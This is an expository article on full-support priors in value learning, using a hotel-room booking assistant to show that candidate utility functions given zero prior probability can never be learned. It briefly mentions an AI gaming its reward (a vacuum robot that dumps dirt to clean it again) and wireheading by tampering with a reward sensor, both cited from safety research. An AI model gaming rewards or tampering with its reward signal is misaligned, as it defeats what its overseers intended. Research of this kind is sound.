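# Full-support priors over utility functions in value learning

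## How an agent learns a utility function from a prior

A value learner is an AI agent that has to infer what a person wants from evidence, usually the person's choices. It starts with a set of candidate utility functions and a probability distribution over them, called the prior. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Researchers call it a reward function when it scores single steps of behaviour. Each choice the agent observes shifts probability towards the candidates that made that choice likely. A prior has full support when every non-empty open region of the candidates has positive probability or, loosely, when the designer has not ruled out any region in advance. Whether a designer should insist on full support depends partly on measure theory and partly on how much anyone can know about another person's wants before meeting them.

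### Why designers leave the objective open

Most AI systems pursue a fixed objective that people write down. Stuart Russell calls this the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and argues that people can seldom write down the objective completely and correctly outside the laboratory. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from a textbook. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

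*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes giving an agent many utility functions instead of one. The discussion forum LessWrong, in its entry on value learning, quotes Dewey as giving the agent "a pool of possible utility functions", each with a probability that depends on the agent's interactions so far. The agent then acts on the average of these functions, weighted by probability. The entry describes the pool as all possible utility functions, but Dewey's phrase doesn't specify that every function is included, so someone has to decide which ones are.

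*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent with a prior C(u) over a finite or countable class of utility functions. When the agent arrives in a state s and receives a reward r, it assigns probability zero to any candidate u for which u(s) differs from r, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. In the paper's chess example, the referee gives a reward of 1 for a won position and −1 for a lost one, so an agent that does not know which positions count as wins can learn this from the rewards. The paper's main aim is to stop an agent from tampering with its own reward sensor. The designer must supply C(u), and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do so robustly.

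Decision analysts use priors over utility functions for a more practical reason, because asking people for their utilities takes too long. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2013) discuss prenatal testing, where even a simplified list of outcomes has 66 entries and interviewers get through about ten an hour. They treat a person's utility for an outcome as a random quantity and estimate its distribution from other people's answers, so a new patient needs to answer far fewer questions.

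Most later work uses the assistance game, a formal model in which a human and a robot share the human's utility function but only the human knows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. At the start, a parameter θ is drawn from a prior that the robot knows, but only the human sees the result. The two then act, observe each other's actions and receive the same payoff. In one example, they make office supplies, and the payoff is θ for each paperclip plus 1 − θ for each staple, with θ between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, so (own arithmetic) the robot should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and the mixed batch in between. Limiting θ to this range excludes the possibility that the human assigns negative value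 to staples.

Russell states the thinking behind assistance games as three principles:

1. The machine has no objective except to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine does not know what those preferences are.
3. What humans do is the ultimate source of information about them.

Without the third principle, the second would not affect what the machine does. Russell points out that if no further evidence could arrive, the machine could average its candidate utility functions into one and maximise that. Uncertainty matters because evidence keeps arriving while the machine runs. Uncertainty also underlies the argument that such a machine has some reason to let people switch it off. Russell lists a result that a robot solving an assistance game never leaves the human worse off on average, but adds that it holds under assumptions about the "support and bias"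 of the robot's prior.

No prior over utility functions, however wide, can address the objection that a person may not have a utility function at all, because every candidate in the prior is a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) correctly distinguishes this doubt from doubt about which utility function the person has. The question of full support arises only for a designer who accepts, at least as an approximation, that some utility function describes the person.

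### The room-booking assistant

Suppose an assistant books hotel rooms for one person. Each room has a price and a score for quiet, and the candidate utility functions are

u_θ(room) = −price + θ × quiet, with θ between −2 and 2.

The example is invented, and none of its numbers are published results. The parameter θ is the value of one more unit of quiet, measured in units of price. A person with θ = 2 would pay up to two units for it. A person with θ = 0 does not care about noise, and one with θ = −1 would pay up to one unit to get *less* quiet, perhaps because they sleep badly in silence. The parameter space Θ is the interval from −2 to 2. Each point in Θ specifies one utility function, so a prior over Θ is also a prior over utility functions.

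This assistant's designer assumes that nobody dislikes quiet and spreads the prior evenly over values of θ from 0 to 2. The user has θ = −1.

This leaves the person worse off before the assistant has learned anything. The average of θ under the designer's prior is 1. If one room is one unit quieter and half a unit more expensive than another, the assistant expects a gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from the quieter room and books it, but the person's utility falls by 1.5. If the designer had spread the prior evenly over all of Θ, the average would have been 0 and the assistant would have booked the cheaper room.

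A first mistake of this kind may not be serious, because the assistant is supposed to learn. Describing exactly what the designer has done to that learning requires a few terms.

A *measure* is a rule that assigns sizes to sets so that when a set is divided into separate pieces, the sizes of the pieces add up to the size of the whole, even if the list of pieces is endless. Length is a measure. The interval from 0 to 2 has length 2, and a single point has length 0. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to complicated sets of points. A probability distribution is a measure that gives the whole space size 1.

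A set of numbers is *open* if, for each number in the set, all sufficiently close numbers are also in the set. The numbers strictly between −1.1 and −0.9 form an open set, but the single point −1 does not, since any step away from it leaves the set. An open set around −1 therefore contains that taste and every taste sufficiently similar to it.

A *probability density* is a curve over the parameter space, and the probability of an interval is the area under the curve within that interval. The curve's height is not a probability and can exceed one. An even spread from −2 to 2 has height 1/4 throughout that range, so the probability that θ lies between 0.5 and 1 is 1/8. The designer's prior has height zero below 0 and height 1/2 from 0 to 2. This raises the same probability to 1/4, because the probability that the designer removed from the negative half has gone to the positive half.

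### From a taste to a choice

The assistant never observes θ. It sees which rooms the person takes, and it needs an assumption that connects the two. This is the *likelihood*, or choice model: the probability of each choice the person could make, given a candidate value of θ. In the example, when two rooms cost the same and differ by one unit of quiet, the person takes the quieter with probability

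1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The probability that the person takes the quieter room is one half at θ = 0, about 0.73 at θ = 1, and about 0.27 at θ = −1. The person is therefore somewhat erratic. Someone with θ = −1 dislikes quiet but still takes the quieter room about one time in four.

The formula is the two-option case of a general rule. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) make the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. The room example sets β to 1. They also use the rule for demonstrations, for a shove that corrects a robot's arm and for a press of the off switch. In each case the analyst has to specify what else the person could have done.

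One derivation of the curve supposes that the person perceives each room's utility with a random error and chooses whichever room seems better at that moment. The person then chooses the quieter room whenever θ is larger than the other room's error minus the quieter room's error. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out. The formula above is then exactly the probability that this difference is below θ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the rule's names in different fields as the Boltzmann distribution, multinomial logit and, for pairs, the Bradley–Terry model.

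Another derivation starts from Luce's choice axiom, under which the presence of other options does not affect how a person chooses between two given ones. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a known defect of the axiom. A person with θ = 0 who is offered a quiet room and a noisy room at the same price takes each half the time. If the noisy room is listed twice, the rule reduces the quiet room's share to a third, even though the rooms are the same. This problem does not arise in choices between two distinct rooms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the rule is useful but urges researchers to look for alternatives, since it is only one plausible model of a noisy chooser.

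The likelihood also depends on what the person is trying to do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this point about assistance games, where the robot's interpretation of an action depends on the human's whole policy. A guest who takes the noisy room to teach the assistant about their preferences gives stronger evidence than one who takes it half asleep, but an assistant with a single fixed likelihood formula would treat the two choices alike.

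Despite its faults, this model of choice is in daily use. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes how developers of language models show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, train a reward model on the replies, and then tune the language model to score well on it. This procedure commonly links reward to choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same formula used for the choice of room here.

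### One update by hand

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the name "population model" to the parameter space, the prior and the choice model taken together. Once the designer has written these down, the rest is calculation. Bayes' rule gives the distribution after the evidence, the *posterior*. For a choice c,

p(θ | c) = p(c | θ) × p(θ) / p(c).

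Here p(θ) is the prior and p(c | θ) is the likelihood. The denominator p(c) is the sum of p(c | θ′) × p(θ′) over all candidates θ′, or the integral if the prior is a density. Dividing by it makes the posterior total one. Jeon and colleagues note that this sum is often too large to compute for rich families of reward functions, so practitioners approximate it.

With three candidates, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose θ is −1, 0 or 1, each with prior probability one third, and the person, offered two rooms at the same price, takes the noisier one. The likelihood of that choice is one minus the value of the formula above.

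| θ | Prior | Likelihood of the noisier room | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 0.487 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.090 | 0.179 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The candidates −1 and 1 started with equal probability, but after one choice the first is e, or about 2.7, times as probable as the second. If the guest takes the noisier room again, the posterior becomes 0.624, 0.292 and 0.084. The assistant is slowly learning that this guest does not care for quiet. Under the designer's prior, the first row would have started at zero and stayed there, because each update multiplies the previous probability.

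In practice, designers do exclude some utility functions. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer how much a user cares about each of several scored qualities from the user's choices between pairs of outputs. For radiology summaries, there are 29 such qualities. Like the room assistant, the method has a prior over weights, a logistic likelihood and a posterior. It also requires the weights to be zero or more and to sum to one, which excludes any user who would prefer less of a scored quality. One rival method in their tests allows weights of either sign, and simulated users often preferred its outputs. That is weak evidence against the restriction, because they also often preferred the outputs of a variant that kept the same choice model and dropped only the prior.

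The room designer can give two reasons for excluding negative values of θ. Most people who mention noise in a hotel are complaining about it, and a prior that puts no probability on unusual tastes will settle sooner on the common ones. But one guest, whom the designer had never met when writing the prior, has θ = −1. Was the designer justified in excluding negative values?

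## Stating the condition: which regions must have positive probability

The room designer could have avoided the mistake by giving every candidate utility function some positive probability. This is easy for a finite list of candidates, and it also works for an endless list if the probabilities shrink fast enough. For example, the designer can give the first candidate probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, for a total of one. In a small experiment with ten utility functions, Everitt and Hutter gave the nth function a weight proportional to 1/n, with simpler functions earlier in the order. Those weights would fail on an endless list, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and can't be rescaled to total one.

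The room assistant's candidates fill an interval, and no prior on an interval can follow the rule. In any family of non-overlapping sets, such as the single values of θ, at most one set can have probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, and at most n − 1 above 1/n, since otherwise the total would exceed one. Every positive number is above 1/n for some n, so we can list all the sets with positive probability, starting with any above 1/2, then any others above 1/3, and so on. Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every point of an interval. Any prior on [−2, 2] therefore gives probability zero to all but countably many values of θ. Under a uniform prior, every single value has probability zero, including the guest's θ = −1.

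### The debate over regularity

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a rational person may give probability zero to something possible. The principle that forbids it is called *regularity*. Abner Shimony gave an early form of it in terms of betting. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes his definition, on which a set of betting rates is strictly incoherent if someone could choose stakes so that the bettor cannot gain in any possible outcome and loses in at least one. Ordinary coherence rules out only a guaranteed loss. If the room designer would sell for nothing a bet that pays a dollar when θ is below 0, the designer is coherent but not strictly coherent, because the sale could lose a dollar and could never gain one.

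Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, reconstructs the main arguments for regularity and rejects all of them. Brian Skyrms gave a version of the betting argument in 1980. Easwaran replies that an expected value of zero does not by itself make a bet fair. The seller can refuse the bet because it offers a possible loss and no possible gain.

Also in 1980, David Lewis gave an argument based on learning. The usual formula for updating on a proposition divides by its probability, so an agent cannot use the formula to learn something that had probability zero. Easwaran answers that conditional probability need not come from that formula. Karl Popper's axioms, for instance, treat conditional probability as basic and define it even when the condition has probability zero.

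Another argument is that zero ought to mean impossible, since otherwise zero would represent two different attitudes. Easwaran treats the numbers as only part of the model, which also contains a set of possibilities. An impossible proposition corresponds to the empty set, while "θ is exactly −1" corresponds to a nonempty one. When propositions have the same probability, he suggests ranking them by conditional probabilities or subset relations. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, accepts that such rankings put possible events above impossible ones, but gives a counterexample to them on other grounds.

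Lewis's remaining argument, which matters most for a value learner, is that an agent that starts with zero probability for a proposition "would stubbornly refuse to believe" it whatever the evidence. Easwaran points out that the usual examples of possible propositions with probability zero are infinitely precise, such as that the centre of a dart lands exactly on a given line. If an agent can observe something that precise, a suitable account of conditional probability lets the agent learn from it. If it can't, no evidence would justify believing the proposition, so doubting it isn't stubborn.

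This reply covers "θ is exactly −1", because no finite record of room choices could distinguish −1 from every value close to it. It does not cover "θ is below 0", because a guest who keeps taking the noisier room provides ordinary evidence for that, and a reasonable observer would come to believe it. Lewis's complaint therefore holds against a prior that gives zero probability to an interval, even if it fails against one that gives zero probability to a single point.

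### Infinitesimal probabilities

Lewis and Skyrms hoped to keep regularity by allowing probabilities that are positive but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. Such *infinitesimals* exist in the hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson introduced in the 1960s. If probabilities can be infinitesimal, every point where a dart could land on an interval can have positive probability.

Timothy Williamson, one of the critics Mancosu and Massas list, objected to infinitesimal probabilities with the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss after the first lands heads. The first toss is independent of the rest, so p = q/2. But the tosses after the first are also an endless run of fair tosses, so it seems that q = p. Then p = p/2, which holds if p is zero but not if p is infinitesimal. A defender of infinitesimal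 probabilities has to deny that q = p, even though the two runs seem to differ only in when they start.

A large set of possibilities also poses a problem for regularity. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, describes an arms race in which critics of regularity point to an interval with too many points for real-valued probabilities, defenders add infinitesimals, and critics respond with a still larger set of possibilities. Pruss (2012), in *cardinality and bayesian regularity*, gives a theorem that if there are more possibilities than values a probability can take, some possibility has probability zero. Hájek takes this to settle the race in the critics' favour. Defenders could choose new values for each set of possibilities, but Hájek considers this quite a departure from the standard axioms. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) defends a theory of this general kind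 and replies to Williamson, Easwaran and Pruss.

A designer of a value learner can leave this dispute open, because infinitesimals would not help with learning. Suppose A has infinitesimal probability and the agent learns B, which has ordinary positive probability. Easwaran shows that A's probability stays infinitesimal, because the updated probability is at most P(A)/P(B), and an infinitesimal divided by an ordinary positive number is infinitesimal. Under the room assistant's choice model, any finite record of choices has ordinary positive probability. An assistant that gave infinitesimal probability to negative θ would therefore never come to believe that the guest dislikes quiet.

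### From single tastes to regions

Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, recommends keeping ordinary probabilities and choosing a measure that preserves "enough" regularity for the problem at hand. For the room assistant, positive probability on every interval is enough for most purposes, because guests with close values of θ make similar choices. A guest with θ = −1 takes the quieter of two equally priced rooms with probability 0.269, and a guest with θ = −1.01 with probability 0.267. An assistant that mistakes one for the other misjudges the value of a unit of quiet by a hundredth of a unit of price.

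The same continuity avoids a puzzle that Hájek raises for expected utility. Suppose that one option pays a million dollars if a dart lands exactly on 1/2, and that another always pays nothing. Both have an expected value of zero, yet the first never pays less and could pay more. This conflict cannot arise over θ for the room assistant. If one booking is strictly better than another for a guest with θ = −1, it is also better for guests with sufficiently similar tastes, so the advantage contributes to expected utility under any prior that gives positive probability to every interval.

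Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result about learning in which a region around the true parameter does the work. Their agent serves a person through a series of tasks. When its plan falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person demonstrates what it should have done. The person's reward function has d unknown parameters, each between −1 and 1. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains all the parameter values it has not yet ruled out, and acts on the ellipsoid's centre. Each correction cuts the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed fraction. No correction, however, removes a candidate whose every coordinate is within ε/2 of the truth. The volume can therefore never fall below that of a small ball, and the number of corrections is at most

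2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε).

With one parameter and ε = 0.1, I calculate that the person makes at most 14 corrections. The true parameter has volume zero, so a proof that tracked only that point would give no limit on the number of corrections. The bound also grows with the number of parameters, d, and is not finite when a utility function has infinitely many free parameters.

### Two versions of the condition

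"Every non-trivial region" can mean every open set or every set with positive volume. Let Π be the prior on the parameter space Θ, and let λ be Lebesgue measure. Both versions exclude sets too irregular to have a size under Π or λ.

**Open-set version.** Π(U) > 0 for every non-empty open set U in Θ.

**Volume version.** Π(A) > 0 for every set A in Θ with λ(A) > 0.

In this subject, full support means the open-set version of the condition, in which every non-empty open subset of Θ has positive probability. This is equivalent to the prior's support being all of Θ. The support is the smallest closed set with probability one, where a closed set is one whose complement is open. If some non-empty open set has probability zero, its complement is a closed set smaller than Θ with probability one, so the support is not all of Θ. Conversely, if the support is smaller than Θ, its complement is a non-empty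 open set with probability zero. Mathematicians call a measure that meets this condition strictly positive.

A *null set* of a measure is a set to which the measure assigns size zero. The volume version requires every null set of the prior to be a null set of Lebesgue measure, which means that Lebesgue measure is *absolutely continuous* with respect to the prior. Absolute continuity of the prior with respect to Lebesgue measure is not enough, because every prior with a density satisfies it, including the designer's spread over [0, 2], which gives no probability to half the interval. For a prior with a density, the volume version holds exactly when the density is positive everywhere except on a set of length zero.

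On an interval, the volume version implies the open-set version. Any non-empty open set in [−2, 2] contains some point together with all sufficiently close points of [−2, 2], so it contains a short interval. This interval extends to only one side if the point is an endpoint, but it still has positive length. The open set therefore has positive length too, and by the volume version it has positive probability.

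The converse is false. The rational numbers can be listed as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. Let the prior give qₙ probability 1/2ⁿ. Every open interval contains a rational number, so every non-empty open set has positive probability and the open-set version holds. But the rationals have length zero, because for any ε > 0 we can cover q₁ with an interval of length ε/2, q₂ with one of length ε/4, and so on, with total length ε. The irrational numbers in [−2, 2] therefore have length 4 but probability zero, so the volume version fails.

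It can also fail for a prior with a density. One example puts an open interval of length 1/2ⁿ around each qₙ and spreads the prior evenly over the part of [−2, 2] that these intervals cover. The covered part has length at most 1, but every nonempty open set in [−2, 2] contains a piece of it with positive length, so the open-set version holds. The uncovered part has length at least 3 and probability zero. If a guest's θ were drawn uniformly from [−2, 2], it would have at least a 75 per cent chance of lying in the uncovered part.

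For that guest, the assistant would still have candidates arbitrarily close to the truth, so the open-set version is usually enough when similar parameters lead to similar behaviour. The volume version matters because many theorems about learning hold for all parameters except a set with prior probability zero. The volume version guarantees that this set also has zero length, whereas if only the open-set version holds, the set could make up most of Θ.

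### Four priors for the room assistant

| Prior on [−2, 2] | Open-set version | Volume version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over [−2, 2] | Holds | Holds | Any set of length ℓ has probability ℓ/4 |
| Even spread over [0, 2] | Fails | Fails | Values from −2 up to 0 have length 2 and probability zero |
| Positive probability on each rational and none elsewhere | Holds | Fails | The irrationals have length 4 and probability zero |
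| Density of height \|θ\|/4 | Holds | Holds | The density is zero only at θ = 0 |

The last prior, with density |θ|/4, is zero at θ = 0 but excludes no region, because the height of a curve at a single point does not affect any area under it. A guest with θ close to 0 barely cares about noise, and there must be many such guests. The even spread gives probability 0.05 to values of θ between −0.1 and 0.1, while the density |θ|/4 gives them only 0.0025. Both priors pass both tests, which require only that a region's probability be positive.

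### When utility has no fixed formula

So far one number has described the guest's taste. A cautious designer might not want to assume that each extra unit of quiet is worth the same. Let quiet scores run from 0 to 1, and let

u(room) = −price + v(quiet),

where v can be any continuous curve with v(0) = 0. The set of candidates is now a space of functions, and no finite list of numbers picks out a curve in it.

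This space has no equivalent of volume. Volume has two properties that seem hard to give up: moving a set does not change its size, and small balls have finite positive size. Let the ball of radius r around a curve be the set of curves that stay less than r away from it at every quiet score. The ball of radius r around the zero curve contains infinitely many curves that each have a single bump of height r/2, with no two bumps at the same quiet score. The balls of radius r/4 around these curves fit inside the large ball and do not overlap. They are shifted copies of one another, so they have the same size. If that size is positive, the large ball has infinite size. If it is zero, the whole space has size zero, because countably many balls of that radius cover it.

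The volume version therefore has no natural reference measure in this space. A designer could choose a probability distribution as the reference, but the test would then depend heavily on the choice. A standard example is *Brownian motion*, a random curve whose changes over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed, with variance equal to the length of the interval. Doubling the height of this curve gives a second distribution. As the range of quiet scores is divided into finer and finer steps, the sum of the squared changes tends to 1 for the original curve and to 4 for the stretched one, with probability one in each case. Each distribution therefore gives probability zero to a set that has probability one under the other, so each would fail a volume test based on the other. Both pass the open-set version, however, because both give positive probability to every ball.

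The open-set version needs no volume, but the designer has to choose which sets of functions are open, and this choice is called a *topology*. In the topology given by the balls defined above, two curves are close only if they nearly agree at every quiet score. A prior made by taking Brownian motion and discarding every curve that stays less than five price units from zero fails the condition under this topology. It gives probability zero to the set of curves close to v = 0, the curve for a guest who does not care about noise.

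Now suppose instead that each open set can constrain a curve at only finitely many quiet scores. The same prior then satisfies the full-support condition. Whatever values a designer specifies at eleven quiet scores, some curves in the prior come close to all of them and make their five-unit excursion in between. The assistant could match the indifferent guest at all eleven scores and still be wrong by five units or more at a score between two of them.

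More extreme choices of topology make the condition impossible or trivial. If each function on its own is an open set, full support becomes regularity, which no prior on an uncountable space can satisfy. If the only non-empty open set is the whole space, every prior has full support.

There is a good case for requiring closeness at every quiet score when an agent will act on what it learns. If v and w differ by at most δ everywhere, an assistant that books the best room according to w loses at most 2δ when the guest's true curve is v, because it may overrate the room it books by up to δ and underrate the best one by up to δ. Closeness at a finite list of scores gives no such guarantee for rooms whose scores are not on the list.

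### Changing the parameter

A designer could describe the room guest by φ = θ³ instead of θ. The new parameter runs from −8 to 8 and describes the same utility functions. An even spread over θ gives probability 1/2 to values between −1 and 1. The same utility functions have φ between −1 and 1, which is only an eighth of φ's range. A prior that is even in one parameter is therefore uneven in the other, so "spread the probability evenly" specifies a prior only after the designer has chosen a parameter.

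The open-set version does not depend on the choice of parameter, as long as the change of parameter is continuous in both directions, because open sets then correspond to open sets. The volume version is unaffected by the change from θ to θ³, or by any other change that takes sets of length zero to sets of length zero in both directions, but other continuous changes can affect it. For example, the Cantor set, which is what remains of [0, 1] after repeatedly removing the middle third of every piece, has length zero, but a continuous, reversible stretching of [0, 1] onto [0, 2] can turn it into a set of length 1. A uniform prior on [0, 1] gives the Cantor set probability zero, so the prior passes the volume version before the stretching and fails it afterwards. Few designers would choose such a parameter, but the example shows that whether a prior passes the volume version can depend on the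 parameter.

Several parameter values may also give the same utility function, as often happens in a neural network. The relevant prior is then the one that the prior on parameters induces on utility functions. If the map from parameters to functions is continuous and reaches every function in the intended set, full support on the parameters gives full support on the functions. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) applies a similar idea in reinforcement learning, where the unknown reward belongs to the environment rather than a person. An optimal action-value function gives the best total reward an agent can expect after each action in each state. The paper chooses the support of the prior on parameters so that the induced prior is supported "on and only on" the functions that could be optimal action-value functions for the problem.

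### Utility functions with the same preferences

A *positive affine transformation* multiplies a utility function by a positive number and adds a constant. It does not change which gambles a person prefers, so many utility functions represent the same preferences. A designer usually keeps one function for each set of preferences, using conventions such as fixing the utility of a reference outcome at 0.

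With three rooms, a utility function is a point in three-dimensional space, and fixing the first room's utility at 0 leaves a plane. This excludes no preferences, because every function outside the plane differs from one inside it by a constant. The tests should therefore apply within the plane, with area in place of volume. If the designer applies them to the original space instead, the prior appears to fail, because the plane has no volume and contains no open region of that space.

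Scale needs more care, because it can affect the choices the model predicts. If choice probabilities are proportional to e^(β × reward), an added constant cancels out, but doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β and makes the person choose higher-reward options more reliably. A designer can fix the scale and learn β, or fix β and learn the scale. The room example fixes both by setting β to 1 and measuring everything in units of price.

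Amin and colleagues also keep the scale of the reward function. In their tasks a person maximises the sum of an unknown personal reward and a known task reward, so doubling the personal reward would change how the person trades off the two. They prove that two personal reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every task exactly when they differ by a constant, so they set the reward of one reference state to 0.

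When the scale carries no information, complete indifference becomes a special case. With the utility of the first of three rooms fixed at 0, the other two utilities form a pair, and rescaling every nonzero pair to length one gives a circle. Each point on the circle is a different set of preferences. A person who is indifferent among all three rooms has the pair (0, 0), which cannot be rescaled to length one, so the designer must add that candidate separately, as an isolated point that is an open set on its own. The open-set version therefore requires it to have positive probability. The volume version, with length along the circle as its measure, does not, even though it is the stronger of the two on an interval.

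The room example fixes the coefficient of price at −1, which sets the scale but also rules out guests who don't care about price or who prefer expensive rooms. If the coefficients of price and quiet could take any values, their possible directions would form a full circle. Values of θ between −2 and 2 cover about 127 of its 360 degrees.

### What value-learning papers assume instead

A search found no value-learning work that requires a learner's prior to meet either version of the condition. The closest statement is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which studies a distribution over reward functions to find out how often optimal behaviour would gain power. One of its proofs assumes that the distribution's support contains a cube, the set of all reward functions that give every state a value between two numbers b and c. Every non-empty open set inside the cube then has positive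 probability, which is the open-set version of the condition restricted to the cube. If an option is strictly best under one reward function inside the cube, it remains best under all sufficiently similar ones, so it is best with positive probability. However, the distribution is a tool for the analyst, and no agent in the proof updates it on evidence about a person.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) assumes full support for the states in its training data, but not for reward functions. It takes reward functions from a general measurable space, which specifies which sets have probabilities but need not specify which sets are open.

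Other works assume that the true reward function belongs to a given set. Amin and colleagues represent the agent's prior knowledge as a set of parameters that contains the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends its results to any permitted subset of reward functions, assuming the true one is in it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) recommends restricting the set to reward functions that are viable given what the analyst already knows. A designer could satisfy any of these assumptions and still use a prior that gives almost no region of the set positive probability, because the assumptions don't constrain how the learner distributes its belief over the set.

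Full support therefore comes to value learning from other fields. The formal condition comes from measure theory and Bayesian statistics, where a related version measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation that favors a true distribution over a rival. The main reason for adopting it comes from epistemology: Lewis's complaint about stubbornness, applied to regions of preferences that ordinary choices could reveal.

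## Why a candidate given zero probability cannot be recovered

The designer of the room assistant gave probability zero to every θ below 0, and Bayes' rule offers no way to take this back. Let A be any set of candidates with prior probability zero, and let x be any record of the guest's choices. The posterior probability of A is

Π(A | x) = ∫_A p(x | θ) dΠ(θ) / ∫_Θ p(x | θ) dΠ(θ).

The prior gives A no weight, so the integral in the numerator, which is taken over A, is zero however well the candidates in A explain x. The posterior probability of A is therefore also zero, provided that the integral in the denominator is positive.

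For the room assistant, the denominator in Bayes' rule is always positive, because the logistic choice model gives every choice some probability under every candidate. Under a stricter model, the denominator can be zero. Everitt and Hutter's agent drops every utility function that disagrees with an observed reward, so if its class lacks the true function, it may eventually drop all of them. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, and the posterior is undefined.

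The result also follows from log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between a proposition's probability and the probability that it is false. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that a probability of zero or one corresponds to infinite log odds, and no finite amount of evidence can move log odds between a finite and an infinite value. A finite record of room choices therefore cannot bring a region that starts with positive probability to exactly zero, so any zero in the assistant's posterior must have come from the prior its designer chose.

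### Cromwell's rule

Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, called it "unreasonably rigid" to hold a belief that no possible evidence could change, and proposed an extra axiom to prevent it. The axiom says that if a quantity has finitely many possible values, none of them may have probability zero. He named this Cromwell's rule, because Oliver Cromwell had advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. For a continuous quantity, Lindley required either that the density be zero nowhere or that no open set have probability zero. The second form is full support. The density |θ|/4 meets the second form but not the first, because it is zero only at θ = 0.

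Lindley made an exception for logic, so a person who has accurately calculated the millionth digit of π may give the other nine digits probability zero. The room designer cannot use this exception, because "nobody dislikes quiet" is an empirical claim about hotel guests. The exception would cover a candidate that contradicts itself, such as one in which a guest strictly prefers each of two rooms to the other.

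One of Lindley's examples shows how easily a modeller can assign zero probability without noticing. A scientist models a sequence of zeros and ones as tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next zero a probability of one half, because the model allows no other bias. A prior over all possible biases fixes this, but it still predicts about one half for each digit of a strictly alternating sequence. A model in which each digit depends on the one before can predict alternation, but it fails on a sequence that repeats the triplet 011. Each model gives zero density to almost everything the next one allows. A designer can therefore satisfy the full-support condition on one parameter space and still exclude most of a larger one.

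### Where the posterior goes instead

A candidate utility function given zero probability provably stays at zero under Bayesian updating. Whether this does any harm depends on what the agent comes to believe instead of the truth.

Compare two candidates after n choices. The logarithm of their posterior odds equals the logarithm of their prior odds plus one term for each choice c, namely ln p(c | θ₁) − ln p(c | θ₂). If the choices are independent and the guest's habits stay the same, the average of these terms approaches a fixed number, by the law of large numbers. That number is the KL divergence of θ₂ minus the KL divergence of θ₁, where the divergence of a candidate measures how badly it predicts the guest:

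D(θ) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

Here p is the true probability that the guest takes the quieter of two equally priced rooms, and q is the probability of that choice under θ. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Since the sum grows in proportion to n, the candidate with the smaller divergence eventually has the higher posterior probability, whatever the prior odds, as long as neither candidate had a prior probability of zero.

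The guest has θ = −1, which makes p equal to 0.269 (own arithmetic here and in the rest of the example).

| θ | Probability of the quieter room | Divergence in nats per choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.111 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.007 |

Within the designer's range of 0 to 2, the divergence is smallest at 0, the value nearest the truth, so the posterior concentrates there. In a typical record of 100 choices, the guest takes the quieter room 27 times. The posterior mean of θ is then 0.04, and about 0.5 per cent of the posterior lies above 0.2, so the assistant is nearly certain that the guest is indifferent to quiet.

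Every candidate in the prior gives quiet a value of zero or more, so the posterior mean stays above zero however long the record grows. Even after watching the guest take the noisier room a thousand times in a row, the assistant will book the quieter of two rooms that have the same price and differ by one unit of quiet. Each such booking lowers the guest's utility by one unit.

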